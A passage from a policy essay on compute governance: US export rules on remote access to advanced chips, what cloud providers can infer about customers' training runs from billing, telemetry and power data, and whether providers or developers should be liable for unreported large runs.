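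Under the new section, a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge", in the same broad sense as in the January 2024 proposal, that they will go to a data center giving certain customers access to a significant volume of computing power. These customers are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 countries in that group, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter still needs a license if the customers get access indirectly, for example through a reseller. Commerce decides applications case by case.

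"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier has to count access at a single data center or across "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data to work as one. Perkins Coie equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, which puts the new threshold at about 760 chips. If a data center in Johor rents 400 such chips to a Chinese company and a linked site in Singapore rents it another 400, the two sites together pass the threshold, though neither does alone.

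It's less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation refers to access for "an entity" in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster describes the total a data center supplies to such companies. If each customer is counted separately, a data center could serve a dozen small Chinese firms with 100 chips each and never need a license. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the aggregation rules. Commerce will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

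Whether a supplier breaks the rule depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. A chip exporter that honestly expects a data center to serve local banks doesn't break the rule if the data center later signs up a Chinese AI company. The change of use creates a new license requirement, which falls on the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster explains that this holds even for someone who took no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made system doesn't remove the requirement, because the rule applies however small the system's share of American content is.

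The rule is weaker for services that started before it was published. A data center that was already supplying a significant volume to these customers must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, to continue. If it doesn't, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it may "face future export restrictions". That sounds more like a threat to block future chip shipments than a fine for the current rental. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable, and Commerce may have preferred a sanction that doesn't depend on those claims.

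There is also an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems pose a smaller threat to national security. But a recommender system and a language model can run on the same chips, so a data center that relies on the exception needs to find out both who its customer is and what the customer is running.

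The Commerce Department has good reason to regulate the data center here. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia may have no office, staff or bank account in the United States, so fines and orders would be hard to enforce. The data center may also be foreign, but it needs American chips and will need more when those wear out or become obsolete. The export rules also still apply to the chips after they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider import restrictions and new license requirements for countries whose governments tolerate evasion. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau's press release, says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions.

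The rule seems to leave out data centers inside the United States, because chips that never leave the country aren't exported or transferred within a foreign country. A Chinese company renting 20,000 chips in Virginia is the kind of customer the January 2024 proposal was meant to cover, but section 744.24 wouldn't require the cloud provider to get a license for the rental.

The rule doesn't require anyone to report a training run, either. Commerce will probably learn from an application who the customer is and how much computing power it wants, and could ask what the customer plans to do with it. Once it has a license, the data center has no duty under section 744.24 to report that training has begun or that a run has passed 10^26 operations. The same November rule does include a reporting condition, but it covers chip shipments. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,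 Thailand and Brazil now need a license, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports on the shipments.

### Computing capacity and training size

The export rule's threshold measures how fast a set of chips can work, whereas a training threshold measures how much work they have done. To compare them, one has to convert TPP into operations per second. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, the threshold comes to:

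12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second.

Chips in a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 3 × 10^17. The time needed for a run of 10^26 operations is then:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years.

The chips would typically work twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, but the run would still take more than five years. A developer would need about 43 times the threshold capacity, or roughly 32,500 H100s, to finish it in 90 days with 16-bit arithmetic.

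A threshold this low could still suit Commerce's aim, which was to restrict computing power that Chinese companies could use for "training or running" advanced models. Running a finished model for many users can occupy hundreds of chips without any training. Useful models can also be trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which are about as fast as H100s at this arithmetic. At that rate, 760 chips would need around five months. A company could therefore train a model that alarmed Washington with little more than the threshold capacity, while staying far below any US reporting threshold.

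Each kind of trigger misses conduct that the other covers. If a Chinese retailer rents 1,000 chips in Thailand to run a customer-service chatbot, the data center needs a license, even though no one is training a model. If a Japanese developer rents 40,000 H100s there and runs them for 90 days at 40 percent of top speed, it can perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The data center doesn't need a license under section 744.24 in that case, because the developer's headquarters are in Tokyo. A law requiring reports above 10^26 operations would cover the Japanese developer, if it applied in Thailand, but not the retailer.

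The export rule and a training threshold also differ in what a data center operator has to know. To apply section 744.24, the operator needs to know how many chips it rents out and where its customers' ultimate parents are based, and it can find out both before service begins. To apply a training threshold, it would need to know how the chips had been used over months. The export rule is therefore much easier for an infrastructure company to follow, so its success would give lawmakers little evidence about whether the same company could reliably report training runs.

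### The Remote Access Security Act

Section 744.24 treats a data center's customers as part of the end use of its chips. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows Commerce's 2009 position without entirely overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act would address remote access more directly. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the bill would authorize Commerce to regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, license that access and impose penalties.

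The House-passed text defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US export jurisdiction from a different location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It isn't limited to Chinese companies or to data centers abroad, so Commerce could in principle apply it to the Chinese customer in Virginia, or to a French developer whose work it considered dangerous enough.

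Under the same definition, the access can be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". The wording is odd because it applies these states of mind to the foreign person's access, and it's hard to imagine anyone renting 20,000 chips negligently. The drafters may have had in mind a cloud provider that carelessly lets in a forbidden customer. The bill makes clear that the definition doesn't change the standard for criminal liability.

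Even if the bill became law, cloud providers would have no new duties until Commerce wrote regulations. Commerce would have to keep one committee in each chamber informed about the risk it was addressing, how its method addressed that risk, and the likely effect on the US economy, but it wouldn't need the committees' approval. The bill doesn't require anyone to report training runs.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists it as with the Senate Banking Committee and still awaiting passage. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler of New York, also tried to attach it to a larger House bill through his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Interest in the bill revived in November after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman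 whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, lists it among at least four chip export bills that lawmakers were pressing their colleagues to pass.

It doesn't seem to have made the final list for the annual defense bill, to which members of Congress like to attach other legislation. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named three chip bills expected to go into the Senate's version: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip measures, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reports that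 congressional leaders have agreed to include the same three bills.

Part of the idea may still survive. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act now contains language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. Until Congress publishes the defense bill, it's unclear whether that language would give Commerce the broad powers in Lawler's bill or only strengthen the November rule.

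Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, comes closer to a reporting duty for cloud providers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026 to stop adversaries from, in Gottheimer's words, "simply renting what they can't buy". According to the news agency IANS in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce when they suspect that a foreign adversary is misusing their services. A provider that noticed a suspicious run and did not report it would therefore break no duty under the bill.

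## What can a cloud provider know about a customer's training run?

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can often tell whether the customer is training a model. It usually can't tell whether the run is large enough to report, because that depends on how efficiently the developer's software uses the chips, and sometimes on whether the developer trains the same model further elsewhere.

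### Ordinary business records

Heim and colleagues worked out what providers collect from conversations with them, public information and the privacy policies of large and small companies. The first five rows of this table follow their findings:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes, mostly as the customer supplied it | Who the customer is |
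| Type and number of chips reserved, hours used | Yes, for billing | The most operations the customer could have performed |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Type and rough size of the work |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Type and size of the work, more precisely |
| Code, training data, settings | Normally no | What the model is |
| Purpose of the rental | Only if the customer explains it | Whether a report might be due |
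| Training of the same model elsewhere | No | Whether the model's total passes the threshold |

The billing records are the most reliable, because the provider creates them itself. The provider also knows how its network is laid out, so it knows which machines could work together on one model. A customer that rents thousands of chips joined by very fast links is more likely to be training a large model than one whose chips are spread out over ordinary connections.

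Providers' terms of service generally bar them from looking at customers' code and data without permission, unless they need to for maintenance or the law compels them. The provider therefore doesn't know how many parameters the model has or how much text it is trained on, and has to estimate the size of the run from the hardware.

### From chip-hours to operations

Heim and colleagues argue that non-confidential data, most of which providers already have, can show what type of work a customer did and how much computing power it used. The amount of computing power is easier to estimate. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already pointed out that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Billing records don't show how close the chips came to their top speed, so the provider has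 to assume they reached it, which gives an upper bound on the number of operations the customer ran.

An H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, and 90 days is about 7.78 million seconds. For the 20,000 chips in the hypothetical case, the upper bound is:

20,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

At 40 percent of top speed, the same chips would perform only about 6 × 10^25 operations. The provider's upper bound would then be well over the 10^26 threshold even though the run was well under it. The developer would have to achieve about 65 percent of top speed to reach the threshold, which is more than large training runs usually reach.

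In the hypothetical case, at 40 percent, the rental alone would not have required a report from anyone. But if the developer also ran another 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on its own computers, the total under the FRONTIER Act's way of counting would be just over 10^26 and a report would be due, even though the provider's records would be the same.

Even the upper bound depends on an assumption about the customer's arithmetic. A provider that doesn't know whether the customer uses the faster 8-bit arithmetic would have to double its bound to about 3 × 10^26 operations. Specialists' estimates also vary. Heim and colleagues wrote that a run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent of top speed, but at the 16-bit speed used here, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26.

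A provider can also take measurements from the hardware, which Heim and colleagues call an empirical estimate. It might count the instructions each chip executes, or the data moving in and out of the chip's memory. These figures are more accurate than billing records but can still be too high, since some of the operations may be unrelated to training the model. A more common measurement, the percentage of time a chip is busy, is a limited guide to how much computation it performs. A chip can be busy almost all the time and still achieve only 40 percent of its top speed, because busy time includes slow tasks such as moving data.

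### Telling training from other work

An upper bound of 1.5 × 10^26 doesn't establish that the customer trained anything. A company could rent the same 20,000 chips to answer chatbot users' questions or to train forty small models. To narrow down the possibilities, the provider needs workload classification, a method for working out what kind of job the chips are doing without reading the customer's code.

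Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to be fairly easy to recognize because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns, and have little contact with the outside internet. Six commercial providers told them in interviews that they often already collect this kind of information to improve their services. In earlier research, classifiers (programs that learn to sort data into categories) had told apart ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that results on real customers might be worse, and that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

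Four studies from 2026 tested newer methods, and one is close to what a provider might do in practice. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. The study ran 162 different jobs a total of 1,404 times on nine models of chip, then trained a classifier to separate training from everything else.

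The other three studies measured electricity from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but gave the detector no examples of training. The detector learned what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged anything different. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured electricity where it enters the building. They looked for a pattern that repeats about once a second during training, in which chips use high power to compute and then less power while they exchange results.

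| Test | Data | Success rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | About 117 chip-hours, nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy; found 98.9% of training | 3.06% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings, one chip | 97% accuracy across training, other AI work and non-AI work | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings, one chip | Found at least 99.9% of training | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle |
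| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | Found at least 96% of training | 1%, set in advance |

These are good results for measurements that require so few resources. Detection becomes less reliable when a customer disguises its work, falling as low as 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test.

A false-positive rate of 3 percent can produce a lot of mistakes if most customers aren't training. Suppose a provider has 200 customers with large clusters, of whom 10 are training, and the rate in Rahman and Tajdari's test applies to each customer. The classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 6 of the other 190, so more than a third of the flagged customers wouldn't be training. The provider could raise the score needed for a flag, as Rahman and Tajdari expect it would, but then it would miss more training.

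In practice a provider would judge a customer on more than 30 seconds of data. It could watch for weeks and combine readings from thousands of chips. It would have to, because Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip, and 20,000 separate monitors with the same error rate would raise more than 2,000 an hour. Combining readings removes random errors but does little for a customer whose ordinary work resembles training, since that customer will look suspicious constantly. Kimpson and colleagues found that other loads with a similar cycle also set off their building-level detector.

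Kimpson's method has a different weakness in a commercial cloud, because it requires recordings of everything the customer is allowed to do. When Kimpson left idle periods out of those recordings, the monitor signaled an alarm during 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. Cloud customers constantly change their software, usually without warning the provider. The method seems better suited to a treaty inspector with a short list of permitted jobs.

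None of the studies took measurements on a cluster anywhere near as large as a reportable run would use. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight chips, Kimpson's experiments used a model with only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measured data from a large facility. Large runs may be easier to detect. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, training on several chips was harder to mistake for another workload because the traffic between chips gave the classifier more information.

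Reinforcement learning may be harder to detect, because much of the work is producing answers, which looks like serving users, rather than updating parameters. The studies focus on more conventional training and fine-tuning, so their accuracy figures may not apply to reinforcement learning, which the FRONTIER Act would count toward the threshold.

A classifier also can't determine the size of a model's whole training run. It can label a block of chip-hours as training, which lets the provider exclude time the customer spent serving users. Traffic records may show which machines were working together. With both, the provider can estimate fairly well the size of the largest run on its own machines.

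### Runs split between providers

If the developer in the hypothetical case rents 10,000 chips from each of two cloud providers instead of 20,000 from one, each provider calculates an upper bound of about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. That is below the threshold, so neither has anything to report. Providers can also miss a run that actually passes the threshold. If a developer rents 10,000 chips from each of four providers and runs them at 40 percent of top speed, it performs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, yet each provider still calculates a bound of 7.7 × 10^25.

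A customer may split a training run among providers for innocent reasons. One provider may not have enough chips available, or may be cheaper for one stage of training than for another. The fact that a customer also rents elsewhere is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers estimate how fast a customer can compute, as well as the total amount of compute it uses. If a customer trains part of a model on one large cluster and then moves to another, the rate would be high on both, even if neither total reached the threshold. The rate is less useful when the customer uses several smaller clusters at the same time.

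Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They examined ways of splitting or modifying work to avoid regulation, and concluded that providers with realistic capabilities could probably detect these methods. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this conclusion depends on each provider being able to classify the work on its own chips.

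Providers could also share information. The news site Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* proposes a government program for this, and Egan and Heim want the government to explain what providers may share under US antitrust law. But adding up a customer's rentals gives a total for the whole company, while the threshold applies to a single model. For a large developer, the total is little help in determining whether any one model used 10^26 operations. According to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone on H100s at $2 an hour, the chips could have performed about 1.8 × 10^28 operations at top speed, about 180 times the threshold.

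So to find a split run, the providers would have to work out which of their rentals were used to train the same model. The developer could give each run a reference number and disclose it to every provider involved, but then the providers would again be relying on what the developer tells them.

### Bare metal, encryption and resellers

What a provider can see also depends on how it rents out its machines. In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can take readings from inside the machine. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole machine without that layer. Rahman and Tajdari's results for cloud customers assume that the provider controls the host operating system, which the customer usually controls on bare metal, so they don't carry over directly. The provider still has its billing records and can measure power and network traffic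 from outside the machine. A bare-metal provider should therefore know the upper bound as well as any other provider, but may find it harder to estimate how far below that bound the customer's actual use was.

Confidential computing runs a customer's code and data in a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, so that even the cloud provider can't read them. It makes less difference than its name suggests, because most providers don't read customers' code and data anyway, and they can still see how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much electricity is used.

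The same technology could eventually give a provider more information. Heim and colleagues explain that a customer could use a trusted execution environment to prove a specific fact about its work, such as which data it trained on or how much computing power it used, without revealing anything else. The H100 already has the necessary hardware. In 2024, however, nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use, and researchers had done less work on proofs about training than on proofs about finished models. A rule requiring proofs about training today would probably be premature.

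When a developer rents chips through a reseller, neither the reseller nor the provider may have all the information that a provider normally has. The provider that owns the chips can measure their power use and network traffic, but its direct customer is the reseller. The reseller knows who the developer is and what it has ordered, but may not have access to the hardware measurements. If a reseller rents 20,000 chips from a provider, the upper bound for its account is 1.5 × 10^26 operations whether the reseller has one customer or fifty. Traffic records could help the provider distinguish these cases, because machines training one model exchange data, while machines rented to unrelated customers generally don't. The provider would still need the reseller to identify the developer.

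Training can also take place at several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralized training, which uses computing power contributed by members of a community. New training methods that need less communication make both more practical. They also weaken the traffic patterns that would link one site to another, and the paper warns that large runs could become harder to detect.

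A provider that owns all the sites in a distributed run can still add up the chip-hours from its own bills. If the sites belong to different providers, the problem is the same as with any split run. In a decentralized run with thousands of contributors, there may be no cloud provider with a large enough share to notice the run. Transformer argues that this is a problem for later, because only a handful of technology giants and cloud companies can afford enough data center capacity, even if it is spread over many small sites.

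### Developers that own their data centers

Some of those technology giants train large models themselves. When Google or Meta trains a model in its own data center, no separate provider has a bill to check against the developer's report. The same is true of xAI, whose Colossus 1 was the largest AI data center when it opened in August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of research on computing trends, reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since then.

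Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The total is probably still under half when the AI labs inside Google and Meta are included, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These shares cover all the chips a developer used, including those it didn't own. OpenAI has relied on Microsoft, for example, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Much of the world's AI computing power therefore seems to be used outside the leading developers, where a cloud provider may be the only company besides the developer that could notice a large run. But Epoch AI expects the top developers' share to grow within a few years, and if they also build more of their own data centers, cloud providers will be able to observe fewer of the most important runs.

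Long leases create a similar difficulty even when the owner and the developer are separate companies. If a developer leases 20,000 H100s for three years, the chips can perform at most about 1.9 × 10^27 operations, nearly 19 times the threshold. But the developer may use them for dozens of runs, none of them reportable. No new order or invoice marks the start of a run, so the provider has to rely on technical readings to tell when one begins.

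Egan and Heim suggest that large companies using their own computing power should perhaps monitor it and keep the same records as a cloud provider. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more detailed system in which each developer logs all its work by chip-hours and type. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that more auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

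All three proposals start with records that the developer keeps about itself, so their value depends on the auditors. A government could also look at evidence from outside the company. Transformer notes that governments could track large companies' chip purchases. Those purchases show only how much a company could train. A power meter at the building's entrance, like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated, wouldn't depend on the company's software. It might show that the company was training, but would give only a rough idea of the size of any one run.

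### Strong models below the threshold

A provider that reported only training runs above 10^26 operations would miss many of the most capable models, even if it could measure every run exactly. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these models include some that set new benchmark records, and that Kaplan credits rapid improvements in algorithms.

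The figure covers later stages such as reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. So a threshold of 10^26 may still cover the very top of the range, but it covers much less of the frontier than lawmakers had reason to expect in 2023.

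The threshold can now lead a provider to report runs that fall below it and to miss runs that matter. A provider that reported whenever its upper bound passed 10^26 operations would report the 20,000-chip rental in the hypothetical case, although that run used only 6 × 10^25. Better monitoring would solve this problem. It would not solve the problem of the smaller record-setting models, because a provider that hosted one might have nothing to report even if it knew the exact number of operations.

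Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, which the EU already uses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. He expects the change to bring more Claude models under regulation and thinks it could affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the proposal more credible than if it mainly burdened competitors.

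A threshold of 10^25 operations would make the hypothetical case much easier for a provider to judge. The run of 6 × 10^25 would be six times the threshold, so it would hardly matter whether the chips achieved 30 or 50 percent of top speed. If the developer split the run equally between two providers, each would host about 3 × 10^25 operations and could recognize its half as reportable without knowing about the other half.

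A provider that relied on the upper bound alone would have to examine more customers. At 40 percent of top speed, about 3,250 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, and renting them costs around $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Using the upper bound, the provider would have to look into anyone who rented about 1,300 for that long, which costs less than $6 million. Many of those customers would be running finished models or doing scientific work, and the provider would need a reliable classifier to exclude them.

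The number of large models is growing too. Epoch AI projected how many models will pass various thresholds and concluded that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of them or raise the threshold over time. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more and more ordinary models will pass any fixed threshold. But better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. Egan and Heim recommended in 2023 that the government review the threshold periodically, but no threshold can separate dangerous models from ordinary ones if both use similar amounts of computing power.

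Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the number of operations only to pick out models for a closer look, and combining it with other measures. Kaplan's post makes a similar suggestion for deciding when developers should slow down. As Radar Digital describes it, Anthropic would combine tests of what a finished model can do, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and an assessment of how much AI contributes to building new systems. Those measures would probably identify dangerous models better than a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but a cloud provider can't obtain any of them from its bills, power meters or network records.

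## Why hold anyone but the developer liable?

A government can require developers to report large training runs and fine those that don't. Most existing rules work this way. Making cloud providers liable as well is most useful when a fine wouldn't deter the developer, because the developer can't afford to pay it or the government can't collect it.

### The argument for developer-only liability

The developer decides whether to train a model, how large to make it and whether to file a report. Filing is little burden for it. To avoid liability for a missing report, a cloud provider would have to question its customer, check the answers and perhaps give up the sale.

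The developer also has the best information about a training run, since a cloud provider can usually work out only the maximum amount of computing done in the part it hosts. If the law penalizes only the developer, which has that information, a court can more easily decide whether a missing report was the developer's fault.

An American developer that has to report its training runs must do so whether it rents chips in Virginia, rents them in Malaysia or buys its own. A reporting duty on cloud providers doesn't apply to a developer that uses its own chips, and it works abroad only if the foreign provider has some reason to obey.

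Developer-only liability is also simple to administer. Commerce expected its September 2024 proposal to cover at most 15 companies, few enough for officials to get to know. If two companies are responsible for each report, each may assume the other has filed it and can blame the other afterwards.

The government can also require cloud providers to keep their billing records and hand them over on request, without fining them when a customer fails to report a run. An investigator who suspected a hidden run could then compare what the developer had reported with the computing power it had rented.

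But the investigator needs a reason to suspect something. If only the developer has to report a training run, the government may learn of a hidden one only through an employee, an audit or the finished model. The developer may think that's unlikely, and it may have little to lose if the government does find out.

### Developers that can't pay

To see whether a fine deters a developer, compare what the developer gains by hiding a run with what it expects to lose. In a simple example, hiding the run saves the developer $15 million, perhaps because it avoids government questions and months of delay. There is a 30 percent chance that the government finds out and imposes a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is

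0.30 × $100 million = $30 million,

or twice the gain. A developer that cared only about money would report the run.

If the developer has only $20 million in assets, however, it can't lose more than that. It expects to lose

0.30 × $20 million = $6 million,

so hiding the run leaves it $9 million better off on average. Lawyers call a company judgment proof if it can't pay the full amount that it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. On a larger scale, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it would never have to pay most of them.

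| Assets the government can reach | Expected loss at a 30% chance of detection | Result of hiding the run |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.5 million | Ahead by $13.5 million |
| $20 million | $6 million | Ahead by $9 million |
| $50 million | $15 million | Breaks even |
| $100 million or more | $30 million | Behind by $15 million |

Raising the penalty to $1 billion wouldn't deter the developer with $20 million, but raising the chance of detection above 75 percent would. A report from the cloud provider could raise that chance considerably, which is a good reason to involve the provider. For this to work, the provider would need a duty to report and a reason to take it seriously, but it wouldn't have to pay any of the developer's fine.

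Shavell's model is about accidents, so it fits developers that miss a report by mistake better than those that hide a run. In the model, a company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimizes the total cost, *x + p(x)L*. But under strict liability (liability regardless of fault), a company that cares only about its average result and has assets *y* smaller than *L* minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. It therefore spends too little on care, or nothing if its assets are low enough.

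Shavell shows that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care then escapes liability. Suppose a developer can spend $1.5 million to count its operations carefully, which cuts its chance of incurring the $100 million penalty by mistake from 10 percent to 2 percent. If it has $16 million in assets, careful counting saves it only 8 percent of that, or $1.28 million, under strict liability, so it won't pay for it. Under a negligence rule, careful counting saves it the full 10 percent, or $1.6 million, and is worth the money. With $10 million in assets, the developer wouldn't pay for careful counting under either rule.

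A negligence rule doesn't deter a developer from deliberately hiding a run, though. The developer can already avoid the whole penalty by reporting. In the earlier example, it hides the run because reporting would cost it $15 million, and a negligence rule wouldn't change that figure.

A company that can afford a very large training run could still be judgment proof, because the money is spent by the time a regulator arrives. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent of top speed, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s costs about $140 million. A startup could raise $160 million from investors, spend $140 million on the run and have $20 million left. The model itself might be worth a great deal, but a government that considered it dangerous probably wouldn't want to auction it. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, runs costing around $14 million would also need a report, and more of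 the developers covered would have few assets.

Other companies might become judgment proof on purpose. A parent company could set up a shell company with just enough money to rent the chips, move the finished model elsewhere and leave the shell empty. Courts sometimes make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts, but the government would have to find the parent and then prove that it had abused the arrangement. Egan and Heim expected shell companies to become less useful for this once a federal rule, due to start in January 2024, required companies to disclose their real owners. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the rule no longer covers a shell formed in Delaware. Egan and Heim's other suggestion, that a government team investigate and spot-check the few companies seeking so much computing power, doesn't depend on that rule.

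A foreign developer can have plenty of money and still be judgment proof in the United States. If it has $2 billion at home and $5 million in American bank accounts, a US fine may put only the $5 million at risk. It has more to lose if it depends on American customers or investors, since the government could threaten its access to them. That threat may not matter to a developer that sells only in its own country.

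A well-funded American laboratory doesn't fit this picture. A $100 million penalty would equal about a day of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and may be too little to deter a company of its size. If hiding a run were worth $1 billion and the chance of detection were 30 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $3.3 billion to deter it. But lawmakers can raise the fine, and a large laboratory could pay it without a second company being liable.

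The government could also threaten executives with prison, which doesn't depend on what the company can pay. But it would have to be able to arrest them and prove they acted willfully, so this threat is weak against foreign developers and honest but careless ones.

Another remedy is to require developers to hold more assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements can improve companies' decisions about whether to take on a risky activity and how careful to be, but may also shut out companies that ought to take part. In the hiding example, a developer would need more than $50 million in reachable assets for the fine to deter it, and it would have to keep them for as long as the government might still discover the run. A startup that had raised just enough for its chips couldn't comply, even if it intended to report.

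Compulsory insurance would require less cash, but insurers generally don't cover deliberate violations, and an insurer would struggle to check whether a developer was counting its operations properly. Few judgment-proof developers would buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's 1986 example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of coverage spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay.

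Making the cloud provider liable can partly make up for a developer's lack of assets. A provider that faced a penalty for a customer's missing report would probably require the customer, by contract, to repay it. A large laboratory could do so, which means the developer would bear the cost with or without provider liability, and the rule would mostly add paperwork. A startup with $20 million might be unable to repay the penalty, so the provider would have a reason to demand a deposit, ask for proof that the report had been filed or turn the startup away. Provider liability would therefore change behavior most among the developers that fines deter least, as its supporters want, but it would also affect honest startups.

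### When should a gatekeeper be liable?

Gatekeeper liability is a penalty on a third party that could have prevented or exposed someone else's violation by withholding its service or by reporting. Accountants and lawyers can face it for their clients' frauds. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when such liability makes sense, given that the gatekeeper neither commits the violation nor gains most from it, and sets four conditions:

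- The penalties that a government can practically impose on wrongdoers don't deter enough of them.
- Gatekeepers don't have enough private incentive to police the wrongdoers.
- Gatekeepers can reliably prevent the violation, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have.
- Legal rules can make gatekeepers do this at a reasonable cost.

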